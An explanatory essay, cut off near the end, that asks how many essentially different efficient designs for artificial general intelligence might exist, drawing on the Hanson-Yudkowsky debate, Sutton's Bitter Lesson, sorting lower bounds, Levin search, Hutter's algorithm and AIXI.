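# How Many Efficient Designs for Artificial General Intelligence Are There?

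## What counts as a different design, and what counts as equally efficient

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a capable human can, including learning new ones. Since the 1950s, some researchers have tried to build one by writing knowledge and rules of reasoning into it as symbols, while others have trained networks of simple units on examples and hoped the abilities would form there. The strongest systems of 2026 come from the second approach, though people disagree about whether any of them is AGI yet. We still don't know how many designs would work efficiently. There could be dozens, a handful, or just one with many small variations, and the count depends largely on what we call a different design and what we call efficient.

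Most of the vocabulary comes from neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that takes in numbers encoding a text or a picture, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern, and outputs other numbers. The pattern is called the architecture. One example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies most chatbots. The pattern contains adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training sets the weights. Over a very large number of examples, a learning rule adjusts them slightly in whatever direction improves a score. The objective defines what the score measures, such as how well the network predicts the next word. Inference means running the trained network to get an answer. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training or inference takes.

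A design is everything the builders choose: the architecture, the learning rule, the objective, and the software around the model. It does not include the weights, which come from training.

The goal also needs to be defined. Kurshan (2023), in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach to Heterogeneous*, notes that researchers describe AGI in conflicting ways and that some deny there is any such thing. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the University of California, Riverside, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and rejects the idea that it is one unified capacity. A machine may be superhuman in one domain and worse than most people in another. If that is right, two designs that both qualify as AGI can have very different strengths, and comparing the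 resources they need to reach a given ability requires specifying which ability. The simplest solution is to use a fixed list of tasks with a pass mark on each. Designs are then compared by the resources they need to pass every task, with no credit for ability beyond the pass mark. This is a little hard on designs with uneven abilities, since the total resources they need may depend on the one task they do worst.

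### Levels at which designs differ

If two laboratories train the same transformer, one on Nvidia's chips and one on Google's, they are using the same design, though the hardware differs and the cost may too. If one of them replaces the transformer with a network that reads its input step by step and keeps a running summary, the designs differ in architecture. If both keep the transformer, but one trains it to predict text and the other rewards it for finishing tasks, they differ in objective. If they use different methods to adjust the weights, they differ in learning rule.

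The learned algorithm is a further level. It is the method that the trained network uses to do something like add numbers or parse a sentence. The builders do not choose it, so it is not part of the design, but it is often what people mean by "the algorithm" for intelligence. It might vary between training runs of a single design, and different designs might also learn the same algorithm.

People talk past each other about what counts as a different design. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, posits a sharp threshold for general intelligence. A commenter had to ask whether that threshold lay in the architecture of the mind, in the learning algorithms that the architecture runs, or in the content that those algorithms learn. Most arguments about the number of designs would be better if they specified which of these they meant. Kurshan,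 for example, sorts the proposed routes to AGI into four families: symbolic, universalist (weighing up all possible programs), connectionist (neural networks) and hybrid. Kurshan classes GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as a hybrid because it could call on Wolfram Alpha, a symbolic calculator. But its architecture was a transformer, like those of its rivals, so whether it counts as a separate design depends on whether the calculator is part of the design.

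The rest of the surrounding software raises the same question. To work through a long task, a model needs a harness, the program that passes it each new observation, keeps a record of what has happened and sends its moves back. The same model might solve 60 of a hundred unfamiliar puzzles with a harness that shows it only the last few observations, and 95 with one that also keeps a summary of everything it has tried.

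The model is the same in both cases, so counting models gives one design with two results, while counting whole systems gives two designs, only one of which passes if the pass mark is 90. Giving every model the same harness makes sense for comparing models, but a forecaster who wants to know when some system will do a job should look at the whole system. The scores alone don't show which system is more efficient, because that also depends on what each run cost.

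### Cheap in what?

Builders pay for data, energy, compute to train the model and then run it, and memory to hold its weights and a record of the current task. A design can use one of these efficiently and another wastefully.

Ranking designs by energy use can give a very different order from ranking them by skill. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go in 2016, drew about 170 kilowatts during the games, according to reports collected by Kurshan. The human used about 20 watts, so the better player used some 8,500 times as much power. Energy for training and energy for running should also be counted separately, as estimates for GPT-4 in the same collection show. Training it took between 51,772 and 62,318 megawatt-hours, and serving it took about 260 megawatt-hours a day. These are outside guesses and are now old, but if they are anywhere near right, running the model had used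 more energy than training it after 200 to 240 days.

So the cheapest design may depend on how long one means to use it. Take two invented designs that pass the same bar. P costs $100 million to train and $1 million a month to run. Q costs $10 million to train and $4 million a month to run. After *n* months the totals, in millions, are

P: 100 + *n*  Q: 10 + 4*n*

and they meet at *n* = 30. Before then Q is the cheaper design and afterwards P is. The two stay within a factor of 2 of each other from the 12th month to the 95th. Outside that window one of them costs more than double the other, and which one depends on the side of the window.

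Economists would say that P and Q both lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no alternative improves on in one respect without being worse in another. A third design at $120 million and $5 million a month would lie off the frontier, since P and Q are both better in every respect. When several designs lie on the frontier, none is best until someone decides how to weigh their costs, which depends on how many months the system will run, how scarce chips are and how expensive data is. A design that learns from a tenth of the text but uses ten times the compute would suit a laboratory that has run out of text, but not one that is short of chips.

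A more general system may be less efficient. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post summarising an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, describes a trade-off between being general and being good at something specific. A system that keeps meeting the same patterns can learn them once and reuse the result with little computation, whereas a system ready for anything has to work more out afresh each time. Different architectures would strike different balances, and the steepness of the trade-off would determine whether the future holds one fully general system, several general ones or many specialists. The post doesn't include measurements of the trade-off. Still, it gives a reason for setting the required level of generality before comparing efficiency, because a design that looks efficient may simply be less general.

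### Counting with a cost ratio

Once somebody has fixed a bar and a way of adding up the costs, counting is straightforward in principle. Let *c*(*d*) be the cost at which design *d* passes the bar, and let *c*\* be the lowest cost at which any design passes it. The cost ratio of *d* is *c*(*d*)/*c*\*, so the lowest-cost design has a ratio of 1. Designs that are not essentially different belong to one group, and each group has the cost of its lowest-cost member. N(*r*) is the number of groups whose cost ratio is at most *r*.

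Suppose exactly five designs, A to E, can reach AGI, and they require 1, 1.3, 4, 30 and 1,000 units of resources respectively. Only A and B require at most twice the minimum, so N(2) = 2. A factor of ten adds C, so N(10) = 3, and a factor of a hundred adds D, so N(100) = 4. If the question "how many designs are there?" doesn't name a factor, then two, three, four and five are all fair answers.

Now suppose a critic decides, on closer inspection, that A and B are variants of one design. N(2) drops to 1, and the single-design view holds at that factor, though neither the machines nor their costs have changed. A discovery can also change the count. If someone finds a new design, F, that has a cost of 0.1 and is essentially different from all the others, every other design's ratio rises tenfold. With A and B counted separately, N(2) falls from 2 to 1, although there is now one more way to build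 AGI.

How large a cost difference matters depends on the purpose. A firm can tolerate paying 1.3 times the minimum, and may not even notice, but a factor of 1,000 is much harder to accept. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years and nothing else changes, E will cost as much in about 25 years as A does today.

Nobody knows *c*\*, so every current estimate of a cost ratio compares a design with the best one known. The ratio between two designs may also change as the required level of performance rises, since their errors may fall at different rates as training compute grows. The number of efficient designs is a separate question from how simple they are, since there might be only one, and a complicated one, or there might be six simple ones.

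The word "essentially" is harder to define. Two designs are essentially different if they remain different when one ignores notation, constants and interchangeable parts. This is easy to judge in some cases from ordinary programming. The same sorting procedure written in two programming languages is one algorithm, but merge sort, which sorts short lists and merges them into longer ones, is a different algorithm from heapsort, which arranges the items in a tree and repeatedly removes the largest. For learning machines, a workable test is to swap one part, leave the rest alone and measure the resources needed to pass the bar again. If that amount barely changes, the part was interchangeable.

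Even this test can mislead, because small steps add up. Suppose we replace one layer of a hundred-layer transformer with a recurrent layer, which carries a running summary. The resources it needs probably hardly change, and the result is a variant. If we keep replacing layers until no transformer layer is left, each machine is a variant of the one before it, but the first and last are about as unlike as current architectures get. We have to draw a line somewhere along the way, and no accepted theory of intelligence determines where, so a claim about N(*r*) depends partly on the world and partly on where we choose to draw it.

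### The single-design view and the many-designs view

On the single-design view, all AGI designs close to maximum efficiency are variants of one design, while on the many-designs view, several essentially different designs are about equally efficient.

The success of one AI method is no evidence against another that nobody has run at the same scale. The usual argument for a single design, which is based on what has worked, is therefore only as strong as the tests the other methods got. Before the results were in, it made sense to treat progress in AI as a list of alternatives, because the chance that at least one would succeed was better than the chance for any particular one. Afterwards, the argument goes, the successes look like minor variants of one recipe, which is to train a transformer on a lot of data and then improve it by reinforcement learning, where the system attempts tasks and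 the training strengthens whatever led to success.

Supporters of the single-design view add that architecture has turned out to matter little compared with data and compute. This evidence can serve both sides. If many architectures reach the same ability with about the same efficiency, then N(2) is large for anyone who counts architectures. Supporters of the single-design view take the same fact to show that architecture is an interchangeable part and that all of these systems are one design. The two camps could agree on every measurement and still report different counts.

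Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, but sometimes much less efficiently. Another argument holds that this universality makes radically different algorithms for intelligence seem unlikely, but it doesn't settle N(*r*), which depends on efficiency. A Turing machine (the textbook model of a computer) with one tape can compute everything that one with two tapes can. To check whether a string of *n* letters reads the same backwards, however, it needs on the order of *n*² steps, while the two-tape machine needs on the order of *n*. For a string of a million letters, the one-tape machine needs about a million times as many steps, a factor far larger than any interesting value of *r*.

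A more cautious version of the view holds that between one and three algorithms keep improving however far they are scaled, and it limits this claim to ordinary computers, which give off heat when they erase information. Reversible computers would avoid the erasure, so they might use far less energy and make other algorithms affordable. They would leave the ranking of algorithms unchanged if they reduced every algorithm's running cost by about the same factor, but unequal reductions could change which one is best. If they halved the cost of A in the example above and cut the cost of C to a hundredth, C would go from costing four times as much as A to less than a tenth as much.

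Flight is the best-known analogy for the view that AGI could have many designs. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did much to bring the term AGI into use, has compared the routes to AGI with aeroplanes, helicopters, blimps and rockets, which all fly in different ways. The comparison is a good illustration of how a broad ability can work by different mechanisms. A blimp floats because it is lighter than the air it displaces, and a rocket rises by throwing mass downwards. Even here the number of designs is debatable, since a helicopter's rotor blade is a rotating wing, so an engineer might group helicopters with aeroplanes.

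The comparison with flight is weaker on cost. The aeroplane beats the other three by a wide margin at carrying two hundred people across an ocean, but it is useless for hovering over a sinking ship. There are many ways to fly, but for a particular job there may be only one with a cost ratio under 2. AGI has a fixed list of tasks, so it looks more like a particular job than like flight in general, unless buyers weigh running costs, data and energy so differently that each picks a different point on the frontier.

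Kurshan's paper has the same problem. Its thesis is that AGI can come about through "a multiplicity of design-specific pathways", with architectures and capabilities that vary with the intended use. Designs for different uses are not measured against the same bar, so their variety does not by itself raise N(*r*). The paper then proposes a single method that would produce these architectures, in which a system learns its own architecture under engineering goals such as energy use and reliability. Whether this amounts to one design or many depends on whether one counts the procedure or the architectures it produces.

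## Whether general intelligence rests on one simple method

One argument that there are few efficient designs has two premises. The first is that most of general intelligence comes from a short method, which a programmer could write out in a few pages. The second is that there are few short methods. The conclusion is that all efficient designs share the same core method and are variants of one design.

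I use "core" to mean what remains of a design after we remove or replace every part we can without making the design much less efficient. Both premises could be true of cores and the conclusion could still be false. "Few" is relative, and the formal bounds on the number of short programs allow a great many. A short method can also be very inefficient. Natural selection is a short method that produced human intelligence, but it took billions of years. The argument therefore also needs the premises that every efficient design must have the short core and that two designs with the same core are always variants of each other.

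*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by the research group AI Impacts of the reasons people give for expecting sudden jumps in AI, examines the first premise in its "One algorithm" entry. If a technology is simple, people might discover it in very few steps, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a large advance. AI Impacts lists three reasons to suspect that intelligence is like this. It evolved relatively quickly. Some people find it conceivable that the mental moves needed for Go are basically all that a large class of intellectual work requires, given a way to navigate many contexts that are each about as hard. And deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, may already be the method, needing only more hardware and some adjustment. The group expects that its list is incomplete.

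If general intelligence rests on one simple method that we don't have yet, finding it might cause a jump in AI progress. If we already have the method and still lack AGI, the remaining work is mostly to get enough hardware. That would normally mean steady progress, though some people expect a jump there too.

AI Impacts objects that society has invented many simple things before and that large jumps in progress are rare. It had verified only about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than roughly ten years of earlier progress. Even if simple inventions cause jumps unusually often, a jump is still unlikely. Anyone who thinks that society has never invented anything this simple needs a stronger reason to expect that intelligence will be the first case, and the group knew of none. It rated the argument weak, but would find it compelling if there were a strong reason to think intelligence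 is particularly simple compared with other innovations, and if very simple innovations turned out to cause jumps that researchers had not yet properly looked for.

This verdict is about speed, and only the first of those two findings would be evidence about the number of designs. The evidence from evolution is also ambiguous. If evolution found intelligence quickly, there may have been one simple design to find, or many different ones, any of which would have worked. AlphaGo mastered Go but could do nothing else, so most of the difficulty must lie in moving among contexts. Of the reasons given, the third has held up best.

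### Architecture or content

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether one AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with the transcript of a live debate from 2011. In the book, Hanson attributed part of their dispute to "an inclination toward architecture or content". They used "architecture" to mean the general organisation that lets a mind learn and grow, a looser sense than the wiring pattern of a neural network. Content is what the mind has accumulated, such as facts, routines and strategies.

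Yudkowsky began his case for architecture with the size of the genome. Human DNA comes to about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of it to be junk. Some 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body, so he concluded that the brain probably doesn't involve a thousand deep insights. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, and the five million years since the two lines split left too little time for complex new machinery to evolve. Yet no chimpanzee does science, even one raised by people. He guessed that researchers still lacked about ten insights, and he was sure that the number was neither one nor a thousand.

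The genome only loosely limits how complex the brain's starting design can be. Ten per cent of its 750 megabytes is still 75 megabytes, about as much text as a hundred long novels.

Hanson thought the human brain held millions of algorithms. He compared it to New York, which is powerful because there is so much in it. He predicted that few people would move to a city with a better layout if somebody built one in the desert. In one of the 2008 posts, he wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

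Hanson also relied on the experience of Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could modify itself and was respected by both debaters. Eurisko improved for a while and then slowed down, and Lenat decided that it knew too little. He moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself. Hanson defended this approach in a post of 1 December 2008. *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC* summarizes Lenat's lesson as being that architecture is overrated, since there is only so much anyone can do before they have to start generating content. Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that Lenat had been trying for fifteen years and that Cyc still didn't work as well as Eurisko. Hanson replied that it had never been clear how much knowledge would be enough.

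Hanson restated his position after the live event in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He wrote that research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers, he added, tend to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of earlier ones, and most successes come when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods with more computing power. He argued that culture can explain the gap between people and chimpanzees, because it brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, after which insights accumulate. He also noted that people of low IQ can't do the most demanding jobs, yet we have no reason to think that their brains lack some special architecture.

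Some fifteen years after the debate began, one reader scored its predictions against developments in deep learning and put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky got the point on Cyc, because modern systems don't need its hand-entered facts. Hanson got the point on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human, but progress since 2012 has depended on ever larger amounts of computing. Hanson also got the point on variety, because he had expected AI architectures to become standardized, as cars did, while Yudkowsky doubted that such different systems could share improvements.

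Other readers disagreed. One argued that if researchers in 2008 had been given the paper that introduced the transformer, they would have got a long way with the hardware they had, which suggests that the method matters more than the hardware. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler architecture and generalised more than even he had argued for. The reader who scored the debate could not find a clear prediction of this in the text.

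Both men were partly right. A language model has a huge amount of content, since training exposes it to a large share of what people have written. But nobody entered that content by hand. A fairly simple design absorbed it and stored it in the weights, which are not part of the design. So Hanson can be right that most ability comes from content even if the design is short.

### The Bitter Lesson

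Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a similar line between method and content in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and that AI developers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

Sutton's evidence is historical. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, but also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Each time, according to Sutton,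 built-in knowledge helped at first and then held the field back, and the breakthrough came from an approach that could use more computation.

If Sutton is right, designs that depend on hand-coded knowledge can be ruled out for a goal as demanding as AGI, but more than one candidate remains. He names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and each comes in many forms. The methods that succeeded in computer vision also kept some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

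Which method works best also depends on how much computation is available. Sutton says that if the available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. General methods do better because computing keeps getting cheaper. A hand-built system could therefore be the most efficient way to reach a low level of performance but be unable to reach a high one.

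Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites later work in two fields that fits the pattern: a review of twenty years of computer vision research, and a reinforcement learning study in which general ways of stabilising training beat field-specific improvements. But these are mostly tasks with a clear score, which much of what people do lacks. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that general methods keep winning but asks for what range of problems this holds.

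### One optimiser or an ensemble

A short learning method may still produce a mind made of many specialised parts. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a forum post, compares two hypotheses about optimisers, which are processes that search for good solutions. On the compact hypothesis, some single optimiser that is not assembled from narrower ones works efficiently on real-world problems. On the ensemble hypothesis, no such general optimiser exists, or any that do are far too inefficient, and general ability comes from choosing, creating and combining many narrow optimisers.

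A design can have a short definition without being compact. According to the post's author, one such design is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes.

If the compact hypothesis is true, a system that gets better at prediction in one field should get better in others too, whereas if the ensemble hypothesis is true, the system has to learn each field more or less separately.

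*How Many Efficient Designs for Artificial General Intelligence Are There?* leans towards an ensemble of methods rather than one simple method, mainly because of evidence from the brain. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a very rare defect has the reverse effect. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. A general face recogniser shouldn't narrow like that. But the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading braille, so the tissue is flexible. The post is described by its author as exploratory and unconfident, and it allows that evolution may have had no route from an ensemble to something compact.

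The other argument for the ensemble comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that gains on some problems must therefore lose on others. The usual reply is that real problems are a small subset with regularities that a good method can exploit. The author accepts that reality has some structure and guesses that the more structure there is to exploit, the more compact the best method will be.

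One commenter objects by comparing searches for the highest point in two landscapes. The first is a single broad hill covered in random bumps. The bumps make it hard to exploit, but the best method is simple because a searcher can only model the hill. The second is a flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes. A searcher who knows where the spikes are can do extremely well, but has to find and deal with them one at a time.

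The comments also propose an intermediate type of system that creates special-purpose processes as it meets new kinds of task. People seem to work at least partly this way. The author replied that the ensemble hypothesis mostly referred to this type.

Neither hypothesis determines how many designs there are. Suppose an ensemble has ten modules, each available in three versions that work equally well. We could build 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different machines from them, but they would all share one design because the versions are interchangeable. If the system creates its own modules, the question becomes how many efficient procedures there are for creating them. There could be one, or several that have little in common.

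### A threshold of generality

Thane Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that the threshold lies in the architecture of the mind.

The argument starts from Turing completeness. A Turing-complete system can model anything computable, and a system that falls just short of this can't. Any agent also lives in a world too large to fit in its mind, so it has to work with summaries. Summaries work because large things follow rules of their own. For example, a ball doesn't behave like the particles in it, nor a market like a trader. But the agent can't know in advance what rules the next level will follow, so it must be able to build any kind of model and plan with whatever model it has built.

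A second analogy points more directly to a single design. A few sensible requirements for reasoning under uncertainty determine the rules of probability. Ruthenis suggests that reality may similarly allow only one way to implement some abilities.

Commenters objected that Turing completeness is a very low threshold. A computer with a single instruction meets it, and so does Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Ruthenis answered that Turing completeness is only a prerequisite, and that a general intelligence also needs an algorithm that can plan with any model. One of them replied that people have combined general-purpose computers with planning algorithms in many ways. AIXI plans with every possible model, and practical approximations to it have brought no comparable gain in results. Ruthenis considers planning with newly invented concepts the hard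 part. People can work out how to play a new game well from its rules alone, while animals have to learn from experience. Another commenter doubted that people are universal in the required sense, because conscious thought can reliably follow a program for only a few tens of steps.

Even if Ruthenis is right about the threshold, the analogies fit several designs at least as well as one. A laptop, a single-instruction computer and Rule 110 all meet the threshold of Turing completeness, but they have very little else in common. They differ enormously in efficiency, which doesn't affect whether a system is Turing complete.

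Probability theory determines the right answer but leaves open which algorithm to use to calculate it. To find the chance that two dice add up to 7, one program can go through all 36 combinations and count the 6 that do. Another can simulate 10,000 throws and get something close to 0.167. With fifty yes-or-no unknowns instead of two dice, the first program would have to go through about 10¹⁵ cases, and the second might need much less computation.

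### Simple or complex, one or many

We can test the inference from simplicity to a single design on tasks that we understand better than intelligence. All four combinations occur.

| | One efficient design | Several efficient designs |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple core** | Finding a name in an alphabetical list | Sorting a list |
| **Complex core** | Flying 200 people across an ocean | Running a large city |

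You can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. This takes at most 20 looks. No comparison is guaranteed to remove more than about half of the remaining names, so any method that stays close to 20 looks in the worst case has to split the list fairly evenly each time, which makes it a variant of halving.

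Sorting is a simple task, but it has several good methods. Merge sort and heapsort can each be written on a page. For a million items, merge sort needs fewer than 20 million comparisons and heapsort fewer than 40 million. They share a basic idea, which is to organise the work so that an item typically takes part in a few dozen comparisons rather than a million, but merge sort merges lists and heapsort maintains a tree. Merge sort usually needs room for a second copy of the list and heapsort doesn't, so the cheaper choice depends on the price of memory. A simple core idea can therefore have fundamentally different implementations that are similarly efficient.

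The long-haul airliner is the opposite case. Its engines, pressurised cabin and control systems are all complicated and all necessary, yet nothing else does the job nearly as cheaply. Information theory has a cleaner example. If you roll a ten-sided die a million times and write down the digits, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list can print it. Any program close to the minimum length must contain the whole list, perhaps in encoded form, and a command to print it. If efficiency is measured by program length, there is only one efficient design, apart from differences in notation, and it is as complex as the list.

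Cities belong in the last cell. They depend on millions of particular arrangements, and cities with very different street plans do about equally well, as Hanson argued about New York.

Suppose someone gives each of the four cells a 25% chance for AGI and then learns that its core is simple. This rules out the bottom row and leaves one design and several designs with a 50% chance each, the same as before. Simplicity favours a single design only if, for some reason, simple cores tend to have only one efficient implementation. For the alphabetical list, that reason is a proven limit on what a comparison can achieve. The argument about AGI would need a similar limit on learning.

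## What theorems about optimal algorithms prove

Sorting is one of the few tasks with a proven limit that the best methods nearly reach. Suppose a program can learn about a list of different items only by comparing them two at a time. Three items have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. Two comparisons, with two possible answers each, can separate at most four cases, so some lists need a third comparison. A list of *n* items has *n*! possible orders (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*), and *k* comparisons can separate at most 2^*k* cases, so every method needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons on some lists. *Comparison-based Sorting Algorithms* (Eberl, 2026) gives a version of this proof that a computer can check. For a million items, the limit is 18,488,885 comparisons.

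Merge insertion, a method from 1959, comes very close to the limit. It pairs the items, sorts the larger member of each pair by the same method, and then inserts the smaller members one at a time. *On the asymptotic complexity of sorting* (Sergeev, 2020) gives a formula for its worst case, which works out to 18,601,910 comparisons for a million items. The minimum for a million items is therefore known to within 0.6%. Finding the exact minimum is hard even for short lists. The limit for 16 items is 45, but *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) proves that 45 comparisons are not enough, and the minimum is 46.

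Other methods also come close to the limit for a million items:

| Method | How it sorts | Most comparisons needed | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge insertion | Sorts half the items, then inserts the rest in a special order | 18,601,910 | 0.6% |
| Merge sort | Merges short sorted lists into longer ones | 18,951,425 | 2.5% |
| Binary insertion | Inserts items one by one, finding each place by halving | 18,951,425 | 2.5% |
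| Weak heapsort | Keeps the items in a tree and repeatedly removes the largest | about 20.0 million | 8% |

Merge sort and binary insertion work quite differently, but they need the same number of comparisons in the worst case at every list length. Even if we treat merge insertion as a variant of binary insertion, three essentially different methods are within 10% of the lower limit. So sorting has several efficient designs, even though we know almost exactly how few comparisons it requires in the worst case.

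The table counts only comparisons. Binary insertion also has to move old items to make room for new ones. For a million items, it makes about 250 billion moves on average, whereas merge sort makes about 20 million. If a move takes as long as a comparison, binary insertion takes thousands of times as long as merge sort. Edelkamp, Weiß and Wild (2018), in *QuickXsort*, note that people generally consider quicksort the fastest general-purpose method, even though it makes slightly more comparisons than others, because other operations often take about as long as comparisons. Their own QuickMergesort splits a list in two as quicksort does, then merge-sorts one part while using the other as working space. The lower bound doesn't determine whether this is a new design or a variant of quicksort or merge sort.

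The limit also depends on which operations we allow. If the million items are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a program can count how often each number occurs and write the numbers out in order without comparing any two items. A lower bound for AGI would have to cover every operation a machine could use, including those no current design uses.

### Universal search

Some theorems describe a single algorithm that is optimal for a whole class of problems, which sounds like direct support for the single-design view. Leonid Levin published the first of these algorithms, universal search, in 1973. It is for problems with answers that are easy to check, such as finding two factors of a large number. It works as follows:

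1. Give every possible program a share of the computing time. A program *l* bits long gets a share of 2^−*l*, so each extra bit halves it.
2. Set a total time limit of *T* steps and run each program for its share of *T*.
3. Check every output and stop if one is correct.
4. If none is, double *T* and start again.

Suppose some program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps. It gets enough time to finish once *T* reaches 2^*l* × *t*. Each earlier round took half as long as the one after it, so the whole search takes a small multiple of that time. Universal search is optimal in the sense that the factor 2^*l* does not grow with the size of the input.

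In practice the factor is enormous. If the solution is 20 bits long and runs for a thousand steps, the search takes about a billion steps. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (Özkural, 2011) gives the example of a solution with about 400 bits, the length of 50 typed characters. Finding it would take about 2⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰, times as long as running it. By this ratio, universal search is one of the worst designs anyone has proposed.

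Reusing earlier solutions speeds up the search for new ones. Özkural's system solved six simple problems in 245 seconds when it updated its search after each one, and in 7,150 seconds when it didn't. For one problem, computing the fourth power of a number, it applied its earlier solution for squaring twice, which made the search 272 times faster. But the speedup depends on how much the problems have in common.

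Other algorithms are optimal in the same sense as universal search. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) compares it with a cruder version that ignores program length. The cruder version runs the first program on its list every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on. Universal search is on that list, so the cruder version runs it at a fixed fraction of full speed and is slower by at most a constant factor. Any method that runs all programs in this way has the same guarantee. Its speed comes from whichever program solves the problem, and the guarantee holds regardless of how that program works.

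### Hutter's factor of five

Universal search spends most of its time on programs that don't work. Hutter's own algorithm avoids this by running only programs that come with a proof. It does three things at once:

- With 10% of the computing time it goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the program solves the problem and takes no longer than some bound.
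- With another 10% it calculates those bounds for the input at hand and notes which program has the lowest.
- With the remaining 80% it runs the program that currently looks fastest, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on until the program finishes.

Let *p* be any program with such a proof, and *t*(*x*) its time bound on input *x*. The total time is then at most

5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (time to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*

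where *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on *x*. Repeated doubling can waste up to a factor of 4, and the running program gets only 80% of the time, so the factor is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5.

The standard way to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about 2*n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes a multiple of *n*^2.81. If a method that takes a multiple of *n*² log *n* exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm already matches it to within a factor of 5 on large enough tables, even if nobody ever discovers the method.

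But the tables would have to be impossibly large. The algorithm must find the proof before it can use the program, and the number of candidate proofs doubles with every extra bit. For a proof of *l* bits, *c* is 40 × 2^(*l*+1) multiplied by a term that grows as *l*². The constant *d* also grows exponentially, with the combined length of the program and its time bound. A proof of only 1,000 bits, about as long as one line of text, makes *c* larger than 10³⁰². A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. The factor of 5 therefore applies only to inputs on which the program would run for something like 10³⁰² steps. In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) claims a version in which the time needed grows only with the square of the proof's length, but it is hard to see how any search could find a proof that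 quickly.

The theorem also requires an exact specification of the problem. Hutter says that for poorly specified problems it "does not help at all", and most of what AGI is supposed to do is poorly specified. For example, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes good legal advice from bad.

A second theorem in the paper states that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest that provably compute it. Putting the shortest such program inside Hutter's algorithm adds only a fixed number of instructions, so the result is short and has the same guarantee of speed. But it reaches that speed by finding a better program while it runs, and that program may be very long. The time spent finding it is included in *c*. So the theorem doesn't show that a design with a low total running time has to be short.

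### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an exact specification of intelligence. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. The value *V* of a policy in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, with later rewards usually counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The intelligence of a policy π is a weighted sum of its values:

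Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(ν) × *V*(π, ν)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν on a chosen reference machine, so simpler environments get more weight.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, achieves the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. It does not quite define a single best policy, because when two actions have the same expected value, AIXI may take either.

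We can also infer very little about how an agent works from a high score. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable policies can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. One such policy follows a lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps, then does anything. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a table covering 459 steps comes within 0.01 of the maximum score. Even with only two possible observations per step, this table would need more than 10¹³⁸ entries. It can still score that well because Υ measures reward but not the computing resources an agent uses.

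### How much depends on the reference machine

The choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. For example, agent A might have values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 in three environments, while agent B has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the shortest programs for the environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so A scores 0.575 and B scores 0.3125. On a machine where the lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits, the two scores swap.

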